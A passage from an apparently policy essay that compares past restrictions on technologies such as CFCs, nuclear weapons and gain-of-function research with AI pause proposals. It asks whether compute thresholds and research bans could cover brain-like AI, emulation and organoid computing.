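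Meanwhile, research has continued. In September 2026, the month the Asilomar report came out, Pașca and others announced that human cortical organoids had grown extensively in mice and formed connections with the animals' nervous systems. Montojo (2026), the president of the Dana Foundation, says in *From Principles to Practice* that the result makes the questions about animal welfare and consent more immediate. Researchers have so far given up almost nothing for oversight, and the guidelines have not yet been written.

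### What the early halts shared

Mint's article attributes the mirror-life moratorium to five conditions: the field agreed that the harm could not be contained, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous work, the community was small, no state's standing depended on getting there first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own projects. The article suggests that the halt needed all five. Other halts happened without all of them. Berg's colleagues expected to contain their bacteria, and governments were already developing blinding lasers.

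All three halts were narrow and left useful related technology alone: most gene splicing, military rangefinders and mirror-image drugs. The people who had to stop lost little. The feared harm was also physical, easy to picture and likely to affect those same people. A biologist could catch the infection, and a soldier could lose his sight.

Human emulation resembles these technologies in some ways, since the field is small and has no product to sell, but its pioneers have not asked for a halt. A ban on running human emulations is more promising than a ban on brain mapping because it would still allow the pioneers' mapping and medical research.

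The search for the cortex's learning algorithm has much less in common with the early halts. Flourish has private funding and strong reasons to continue, and nobody has defined a restriction that would stop its work without also stopping ordinary research on how animals learn. Its researchers may share the fear of uncontrollable AI, but they can tell themselves that somebody else will build it first. Berg's colleagues had less reason to think so, because most of their rivals had stopped too.

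Organoid computing most closely resembles these technologies, because few people would lose anything if it were banned, and a ban could exempt medical organoids. But its potential harm does not frighten the people who would have to stop, because a scientist who trains an organoid would not feel its suffering and might never know about it.

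## Technologies restricted after they had become useful

Early halts stopped technologies that people did not yet have. Attempts to restrict technologies that people already depend on are a stronger test of de Garis's claim that artificial brains would be too useful to stop. Chlorofluorocarbons earned their makers money, nuclear weapons gave states military power, and experiments that make pathogens more dangerous gave scientists knowledge. Governments restricted all three, but some much more than others.

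### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) don't burn, are barely toxic and last for decades. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel deodorant from spray cans, blow foam and clean electronics. AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, an industry table, puts the output of the two main types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, at about 41,000 tonnes in 1950. By 1974 their output was about 812,000 tonnes, according to UNFCCC's *CFC-11 Production and release data* and its counterpart for CFC-12.

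In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases were too stable. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then attacks the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Less ozone means more skin cancer and cataracts. But in 1974 this was a prediction, and nobody had measured any ozone loss caused by CFCs.

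About three quarters of that year's output went into spray cans, open-cell foam and other uses that release the gas quickly. Spray cans were the easiest use to give up, because butane or a hand pump did the same job cheaply. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The European Community adopted weaker measures: a cap on production capacity and a 30 per cent cut in aerosol use.

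The figures below are in thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Those for 1974 come from the same UNFCCC data, and those for later years come from Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament.

| Year | World | European Community | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 812 | Not given | Not given |
| 1976 | 751 | 326 | Not given |
| 1982 | 599 | 289 | 180 |
| 1986 | 748 | 372 | 235 |

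World output of CFCs fell by about a quarter in eight years as their use in aerosols declined, then regained more than two thirds of that loss in the next four as their use in refrigeration and foam kept growing. Halting a single use of brain-like AI would probably lead to a similar decline and rebound if other uses were free to expand.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in the mid-1970s to stop making them if they proved harmful. It looked for substitutes, but slowed the search around 1980 when the threat of regulation eased. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. DuPont then supported an international limit, arguing in a position statement that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective".

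DuPont had commercial reasons to change its mind about restricting CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that CFCs were becoming less profitable, that DuPont had promising alternatives, and that a treaty would create a more profitable market for them. It also gives weight to the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. If only the United States had banned CFCs, DuPont would have lost customers to foreign rivals. De Garis thought that a country would resist a ban for fear of losing sales to its neighbours. DuPont had the same fear, but it responded by asking for a rule that applied to other countries too.

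In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to halve CFC production by 1998, according to ACHR News' *The 1990s*. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and gave poorer members extra time to comply. Smith (1998) suggests that governments might not have agreed without CFC producers' assurance that they had substitutes or could make them.

DuPont still resisted a complete halt. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify "dramatic CFC emission reductions", in a letter quoted in Greenpeace's *Du Pont*. Later that month, after a scientific panel found ozone losses far from Antarctica, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reports that three senators had recently embarrassed DuPont by recalling its old promise.

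Governments then tightened the treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. These countries' consumption fell from 971,342 tonnes in 1986 to 636,588 in 1990, according to UN figures in India Environment Portal's *Drop in consumption level of CFCs, halons* (1992). *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits the treaty with halting 99 per cent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

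Multinational Monitor (1990) criticized the first CFC substitutes because they also damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did. Later substitutes don't damage the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

The CFC ban is the clearest exception to the rule that people can't suppress a useful technology. Families had no reason to defend CFCs because refrigerators could keep food cold with a different gas. Buyers of brain-like AI may also not care how it works if another kind of AI does the same job. Companies that sell language models might even welcome a ban on brain-like rivals, as DuPont came to welcome one on CFCs, which is a reason to check their arguments for a ban carefully.

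A halt to brain-like AI research would be much harder to enforce than the ban on CFCs, because an illegal copy of a learning algorithm leaves nothing in the air to measure. In 2018 scientists who monitor the air reported that somebody was making CFC-11 again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

### Nuclear weapons

Physicists tried to restrict knowledge of the atomic bomb before anyone had built one. Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After German chemists split uranium in December 1938, he asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in the spring of 1939 it published evidence that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard and Fermi then published too.

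Secrecy worked better after war broke out. In 1940 American physicists began sending papers on uranium to a committee that held back the sensitive ones. But in 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that the leading Western researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. The 2026 essay on partial emulations expresses doubt that a large emulation project could keep its secrets. This history supports that doubt, because a single group that declines to join can defeat an agreement not to publish, and rivals can learn something from a sudden silence.

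By 1946 atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, and the United States was the only country that had them. That June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and would not give up its veto. It abstained when a UN commission approved the plan in December, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

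This failure is the best historical evidence for de Garis's argument from military rivalry. It also counts against his hope that frightening incidents would lead to a ban in time, because even after a warning as plain as Hiroshima, the two governments could not agree on who should take the first risk.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. Fallout from earlier tests had turned up in milk and in children's teeth, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had alarmed Washington and Moscow. The treaty still allowed underground tests, partly because the three countries could not agree on how many inspections it would take to tell small explosions from earthquakes. The Americans and the Soviets each carried out more tests after the treaty than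 before it. France and China did not sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty limited who could have nuclear weapons. It recognises the five countries that had exploded a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers. All other members promise not to acquire one and accept inspections, and in return they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The treaty obliges its members to negotiate towards disarmament but sets no deadline. The world's stockpile kept growing until about 1986, when it reached roughly 70,000 warheads, and is now around 12,000.

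In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, but bombs are also expensive, and countries such as Japan and West Germany could rely on American protection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it before testing a bomb.

Rival powers therefore restrained themselves without the world state that de Garis thought necessary. They stopped the tests that poisoned their own citizens and agreed to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, but none of the five gave up its arsenal. If brain-like AI ever gave an army a comparable advantage, the most realistic agreement might be to stop other countries from getting it.

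The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is enforceable because bombs require uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, and large plants to produce those materials. Brain mapping requires electron microscopes, which inspectors could track in a roughly similar way. The search for the cortex's learning algorithm requires no comparable material or equipment, and the closest precedent for controlling it is Leo Szilard's attempt to stop physicists from publishing research on nuclear fission.

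### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

Some scientists alter pathogens to learn what could make them more dangerous, hoping to recognise threatening strains early and prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an accident could start a pandemic. Policymakers call this work gain-of-function research, but the term also covers harmless experiments, because any organism with a new ability has gained a function. The US government has been trying to define which of this research is dangerous since 2014.

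In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible. It asked researchers who were already funded to pause their work voluntarily. Agencies could exempt work that was urgent for public health or national security. The pause affected about twenty projects, and roughly half of them received exemptions.

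NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review limited to proposals involving enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Surveillance and vaccine development were exempt. Only a handful of projects went through the review in the following years. Critics complained that too few proposals reached the reviewers and that the department did not publish the reviewers' names.

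In 2024 the White House announced broader rules, though the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that they were narrower than an earlier proposal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for them. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), that told agencies to end funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to revise or replace the rules within 120 days. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline.

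In the meantime, laboratories had to work out what the order meant. In June 2025 NIH defined the dangerous work as research that makes an agent more transmissible or better able to cause disease, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). NIH suspended 40 projects the next month. Reason (2025) reports that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list of projects, because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards. It also reported that NIH's deputy director had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension in a letter.

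The 2026 rules, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, replace lists of pathogens with a judgment about risk. They name seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility and resistance to treatment, and sort experiments by how likely such an outcome is:

- The government won't fund an experiment that seeks one of the outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it, if the result could do serious harm to society.
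- It may fund an experiment that "could potentially" produce one, but only after an independent body has reviewed it.

Much depends on the difference between those two phrases. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu (2026). In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the same flexibility because no list could anticipate every experiment. The American Society for Microbiology warned in a statement quoted by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service, that halting the broadly defined categories of research would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks.

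The policy doesn't prohibit essential medical products, and it allows a faster review in emergencies. It also forbids federal funding for creating mirror organisms, so the scientists' voluntary halt on mirror life now has some government support. Researchers who break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

The same penalty can apply to a researcher who fails to recognise that her work has become dangerous. A moratorium on artificial consciousness could adopt a similar rule, giving laboratories a duty to look for the danger. This would reduce the incentive they have under Metzinger's wording not to ask, though inspectors would still lack a test.

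Other parts of the policy would work poorly for brain-like AI. It mostly exempts research done purely on computers, and a comparable exemption for brain research would cover every emulation and every program like Monty. It also works through federal funding. Institutions that receive it must report risky work paid for by others, but those that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that the policy itself states that stopping all such research would require new legislation. A similar rule could quickly close a university's brain-mapping project without affecting Flourish.

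NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until the agency had written its own requirements. One passage of the policy allows 120 days for agencies' guidance, and another allows 180. When the policy came out, some tuberculosis researchers had already waited a year to learn whether their work was dangerous. A funder can evidently stop useful research almost overnight, but may take much longer to decide which research it meant to stop.

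### The seven cases compared

The table compares these cases with the three early halts and the neural organoids that scientists chose to oversee. "Visibility" means how easily an outsider could tell that someone was doing the restricted work.

| Case | Benefits at the time | Substitutes | Visibility | Actors | Evidence of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Large and commercial | Cheap for spray cans, later for most uses | High: factories, and traces in the air | Few producers, many users | A theory in 1974, measured losses by 1985 | Production almost ended |
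| Nuclear weapons | Large and military | Protection by an ally, for some states | High for open-air tests and large plants | A few states | Two destroyed cities, then fallout | Limits on tests and spread; arsenals remain |
| Pathogen experiments | Scientific, with possible help for vaccines | Safer experiments, for some questions | Low, except to funders | Many laboratories, few large funders | Laboratory accidents; the origin of Covid-19 disputed | Pauses, reviews and a US ban on federal funding |
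| Recombinant DNA | Scientific, with medicines expected | Weakened bacteria | Low, except to funders | Few laboratories, but growing | None | A short halt, then rules that loosened |
| Blinding lasers | Small | Many other weapons | Moderate | Several states | Known damage to the eye | A ban on use and transfer |
| Mirror life | None yet | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Moderate | A few laboratories | Theoretical | A voluntary halt, still in force |
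| Neural organoids | Research on disease, few treatments | Animal tests, for some questions | Low | Many laboratories | None, and no test for suffering | No halt; guidance planned |

Substitutes seem to matter more than the size of the benefit. CFCs were worth far more to their users than blinding lasers were to armies, yet both lost their defenders once substitutes were available. Strong evidence of harm mattered less than one might expect. Nuclear weapons had the most obvious harm, but the countries that had them kept them. Scientists have agreed not to create mirror life even though its harm was purely theoretical.

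If "too useful to suppress" means that no valuable technology has ever been given up, CFCs disprove it. But the seven cases, like the early halts on their own, can't show how often attempts to restrict a technology succeed, because they aren't a random sample.

The seven cases also can't show which condition made the difference. Even if each of the first five features in the table could only be high or low, there would be 32 combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. The cases can therefore support either substitutes or visibility as the explanation. They also aren't independent, since the organisers of the organoid meeting deliberately returned to Asilomar.

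Nobody knows what would have happened without the restrictions. Some countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty might never have built a bomb anyway, and DuPont might eventually have replaced CFCs for profit. The outcomes for mirror bacteria and organoids could still change, because nobody can build the bacteria yet and the organoid guidelines don't exist.

The choice of cases also favours physical things. Until the late 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption software, which was useful to banks and ordinary computer users. Programmers spread it abroad anyway, and the government largely gave up the restrictions. Adding this case would give the table a failed restriction on something much closer to a learning algorithm than any of its current entries.

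## Whether current AI pause proposals would cover brain-like AI

Most proposals for pausing AI would control chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. Software is harder to control because anyone can copy it, which is how encryption software escaped American export controls. The proposals set a compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of calculations a developer may use to train an AI system. These calculations are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. This approach suits language models, which companies train on thousands of specialised chips. It may not cover a machine that learns as the brain does, because nobody knows how much computing such a machine would need.

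### The limits on training

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes two limits on the computing used to develop an AI system. Countries would ban any system that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. Developers of systems above 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. The countries would review the limits at least once a year, and Miotti expected the limits to fall as better algorithms did more with less computing. An international agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

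Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a stricter system. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would apply these rules:

- Nobody may train a new system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a system that already exists.
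- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must hand over their code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. They may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Up to 10²² FLOP, they need no permission.

The draft would require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a declared facility open to inspection. The ban would have covered some models that existed when the draft appeared, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The ban could last for decades, and the suggested conditions for ending it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems.

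Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) set no numerical limit in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They list the tools governments would need for a halt, from tracking chip shipments to placing auditors inside companies, and grade how ready the technology for each is. One plan they assess would stop the production of new AI chips, which they think might delay dangerous AI by decades even without restrictions on research. That is plausible for language models, but stopping chip production would do little about a program that could run on chips people already own.

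### How a brain compares with the limits

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software.

A person of about 32 has lived for a billion seconds. At Carlsmith's middle figure, her brain has performed:

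10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Both drafts put their ban exactly here. The table repeats the calculation for his whole range. Its last column gives the time that 16 H100s, the largest group anyone could keep outside a declared facility, would take at full speed.

| Brain's speed (FLOP a second) | Total in 10⁹ seconds | Under the 2025 draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
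| 10¹³ | 10²² | No permission needed | About a week |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | Allowed with inspectors' approval | About 2 years |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | Banned, at 100 times the limit | About 200 years |

Scher's group intended the 16-chip rule to make illegal training on hidden hardware too slow to be worthwhile. Two years is slow for a company racing its competitors, but a small team with a promising algorithm might accept the wait.

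Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to perform tasks, and training an AI system usually takes far more. For example, one image-recognition program used about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and about 10¹⁹ to train. Counting a billion seconds partly allows for training, since a brain learns while it runs, but no one knows whether a machine would learn as much from the same number of operations. Carlsmith also left out memory and the speed at which data moves between chips, either of which could rule out a small cluster.

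The largest omission is evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to produce the learning rules and drives in a newborn's brain. Engineers who had to rediscover them by trial and error might use far more computing than a brain does in one lifetime, and the 2025 draft counts large automated searches of this kind as training. Copying them from neuroscience would avoid most of that computing. Progress in understanding the brain could therefore make a compute threshold less effective even if chips got no faster.

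Other omissions could lower the estimate. A useful machine might not need 32 years of experience, and twenty years at the middle figure comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the ban's threshold. Carlsmith was also looking for an amount of computing that would be enough, so a cleverer design than the brain's might need less. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AGI could both learn from scratch and run on something like one consumer graphics card. If he is right, no limit on data centres would stop it. However, Carlsmith thought it unlikely that more than 10²¹ operations a second would be needed, and if the true figure is near that, 32 years comes to 10³⁰ FLOP, a million times the limit, and the thresholds would work very well.

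Building an emulation might not involve training as the 2025 draft defines it, which is adjusting a system's parameters by some method of search or learning. A team that set every connection from a brain scan would not be adjusting parameters this way, although the copy would begin to learn once it ran. The hardware would probably still make the project detectable. The April 2026 memo on emulation estimated that it would require about 20,000 H100s, far too many to keep outside a declared facility.

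### What the bans on research would reach

Miotti's treaty also forbids anyone to develop or use human-level AI, however little computing it takes. His definition of AI includes any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human", whether in software, hardware or some "other context". A human emulation fits this definition. The treaty would therefore prevent the outcome Eth hoped for, in which emulated people arrive first and make other AI safe.

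The treaty's effect on earlier stages of the work is less clear. A government could accuse Flourish of developing human-level AI, and Flourish could reply that it was only developing an efficient model for consumer devices. Miotti defines "algorithmic improvement" but includes no article prohibiting it, so a scientist who worked out the cortex's learning rule and published it would probably not have violated the treaty.

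The 2025 draft restricts research that would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Its examples include methods that greatly reduce the computing needed to train a general-purpose AI. The coalition would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must forbid. Countries could not fund, publish or teach the forbidden research.

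Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they would do it here because better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its makers would then no longer need permission. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing by itself.

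They expect more such jumps because people learn from far less data than AI systems do, which suggests much better algorithms exist. If Flourish found what it is looking for, the discovery would closely match the draft's description of restricted research.

The commentary on the draft lists "connectomics, brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms" among the fields that the coalition might restrict later if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. De Garis's machine in Brussels ran a fast genetic algorithm, so his work would have been on the list. Connectomics is listed as a way of building AI, so officials would have to decide whether to close the microscope laboratories that map brains or only to stop people from turning the maps into programs.

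The head of the coalition's technical body could change the boundaries of restricted research at once if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Letting the rule change as people learn more is a sensible answer to the Collingridge dilemma, but it also means that a laboratory could lose its funding partway through a mapping project that takes years.

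| Work | 2023 draft | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the cortex's learning algorithm | Allowed until it counts as developing human-level AI | Restricted if officials think it would advance superintelligence |
| Human emulation | Banned | Possibly restricted; its chips would be under inspection |
| Brain mapping | Allowed | Allowed at first, with a possible restriction later |
| More efficient neuromorphic chips | Allowed | Restricted if they count as AI chips |
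| Organoid computing | Unclear | Unclear |

The fourth row is surprising because few people fear neuromorphic chips. The 2025 draft restricts the design of more efficient AI chips because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. Work on low-power chips like Loihi could therefore be halted before brain mapping is. Flourish's planned system would raise the same worry about concealment much more strongly.

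A compute threshold can't be applied to organoids, because living neurons don't perform floating-point operations. Miotti's "other context" might include them, but no organoid comes close to human-level performance. Neither draft is about suffering, so a conscious machine that posed no danger to people could be legal under both.

The 2025 draft exempts research on particular applications, including medical diagnosis and drug discovery. A team that mapped a brain to study Alzheimer's disease would probably be exempt. The team that worked out how a circuit in the elephantnose fish learns would have a weaker claim to the exemption, because its result is about learning in general.

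### Whether anyone could enforce them

Barnett and colleagues give the tracking of key researchers their highest grade for technical readiness, and a ban on specific lines of algorithm research a medium grade. These grades cover only the technology. A government could track researchers without any new technology, but it would still have to identify which ones to track.

It may be possible to monitor the researchers who develop language models. Scher's group estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Inspectors could interview them, check where they work and protect colleagues who report violations. The field of brain emulation is even smaller, and offering its researchers other work would cost little. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, is a precedent. It kept Soviet weapons scientists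 in peaceful research so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

A new learning algorithm would be hard for the draft agreement to control. Scher's group concedes that work on a different kind of machine intelligence "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware", and that the agreement would fail if an approach that needed much less computing succeeded. The draft's wording covers brain-like AI, but its strongest tools, chip counts and inspectors in data centres, may not work against it.

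Byrnes doubts that a research ban would work, for two reasons. The first is that governments almost never police basic research for what it might one day make possible. He points out that scientists may still study things that could lead to cheap uranium enrichment or home-made plagues, and that it has never been anyone's job to check research for such risks. He also says that the United States' attempt to control the export of an algorithm failed in practice and in court.

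This is a little too strong. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making bombs or fissile material is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private inventor produces it. The new US rules on federally funded pathogen research also judge experiments by what they might produce. But both deal with dangers that officials already know how to describe. Nobody could describe the cortex's learning algorithm in the same way, because nobody knows what it is.

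The legal basis for such secrecy is also shaky. In 1979 the American government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law it had invoked violates free speech. Scher's group cites this law as a precedent, along with the controls on encryption, but says that precedents show only that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures will work.

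Byrnes also warns about researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful. When campaigners call for a pause on language models, these researchers can say they dislike language models too and are building a safer alternative. He reports that many already use words such as "controllability" and "robustness" to describe their work. He thinks most of them are sincere, which makes them more persuasive to colleagues and regulators.

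Brain-like research is well placed to benefit from an exemption for "safe alternatives". Its supporters can say that a machine modelled on people will be easier to understand or more humane, and that may be true of a faithful emulation. But the exemption could also protect the search for the cortex's algorithm, which Byrnes considers the more dangerous kind of brain-like research. The 2025 draft avoids this problem by covering approaches other than machine learning, but officials would still have to judge projects that the applicants understand far better than they do.

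The 2026 essay on partial emulations accepts that nobody can stop people from thinking about how minds work, but argues that a treaty, professional norms and social stigma together could still delay AGI considerably. Scientists build on one another's results, so a researcher who feels guilty about an idea, or is afraid to share it, slows everyone who would have used it. Scher's group agrees that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, and would target publication and funding first.

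Byrnes considers that much stigma extremely unlikely. People have warned about superintelligence since Alan Turing's time, he says, and hardly anyone cared until it seemed close. Even now, people are mostly willing to restrict only AI that seems imminent, and brain-like AI rarely seems imminent.

The halt on mirror life gives some support to the essay's argument, since it began as a norm among scientists who had wanted to build the organisms. Similar norms would probably slow university research on the cortex, which depends on grants and journals. They would slow Flourish less, because it can keep its results private. They could also do harm, because a frightened researcher who accidentally discovered a dangerous algorithm might hide it. The 2025 draft includes a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, which is meant to prevent this.

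### The pauses of 2026

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement asking for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. In 2026, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" also called for restraint, and OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training.

De Garis thought that economic pressure would keep companies from stopping. Two of the most successful AI developers did stop valuable work without a ban, but this is weak evidence against him, because customers can keep using existing models during a pause in training. His claim was about machines that people had come to depend on, so a fair test would be an attempt to withdraw those machines.

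A company that pauses alone also decides when to start again, and its rivals can keep working during the pause. Scher's group estimated in 2025 that if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries agreed to pause but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. A single company's pause would presumably gain less time than either.

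Neither company's pause binds Flourish or the Thousand Brains Project. The 2025 statement is broader because it covers superintelligence built by any method, but it provides no inspectors to check compliance.

A long pause on language models alone could speed up brain-like research. Investors who want more efficient AI would have fewer other places to put their money, and skilled engineers would be looking for work. Scher's group warns that an agreement against machine learning alone might push researchers towards new approaches that its definitions didn't cover. The search for the cortex's learning algorithm would be an obvious choice.
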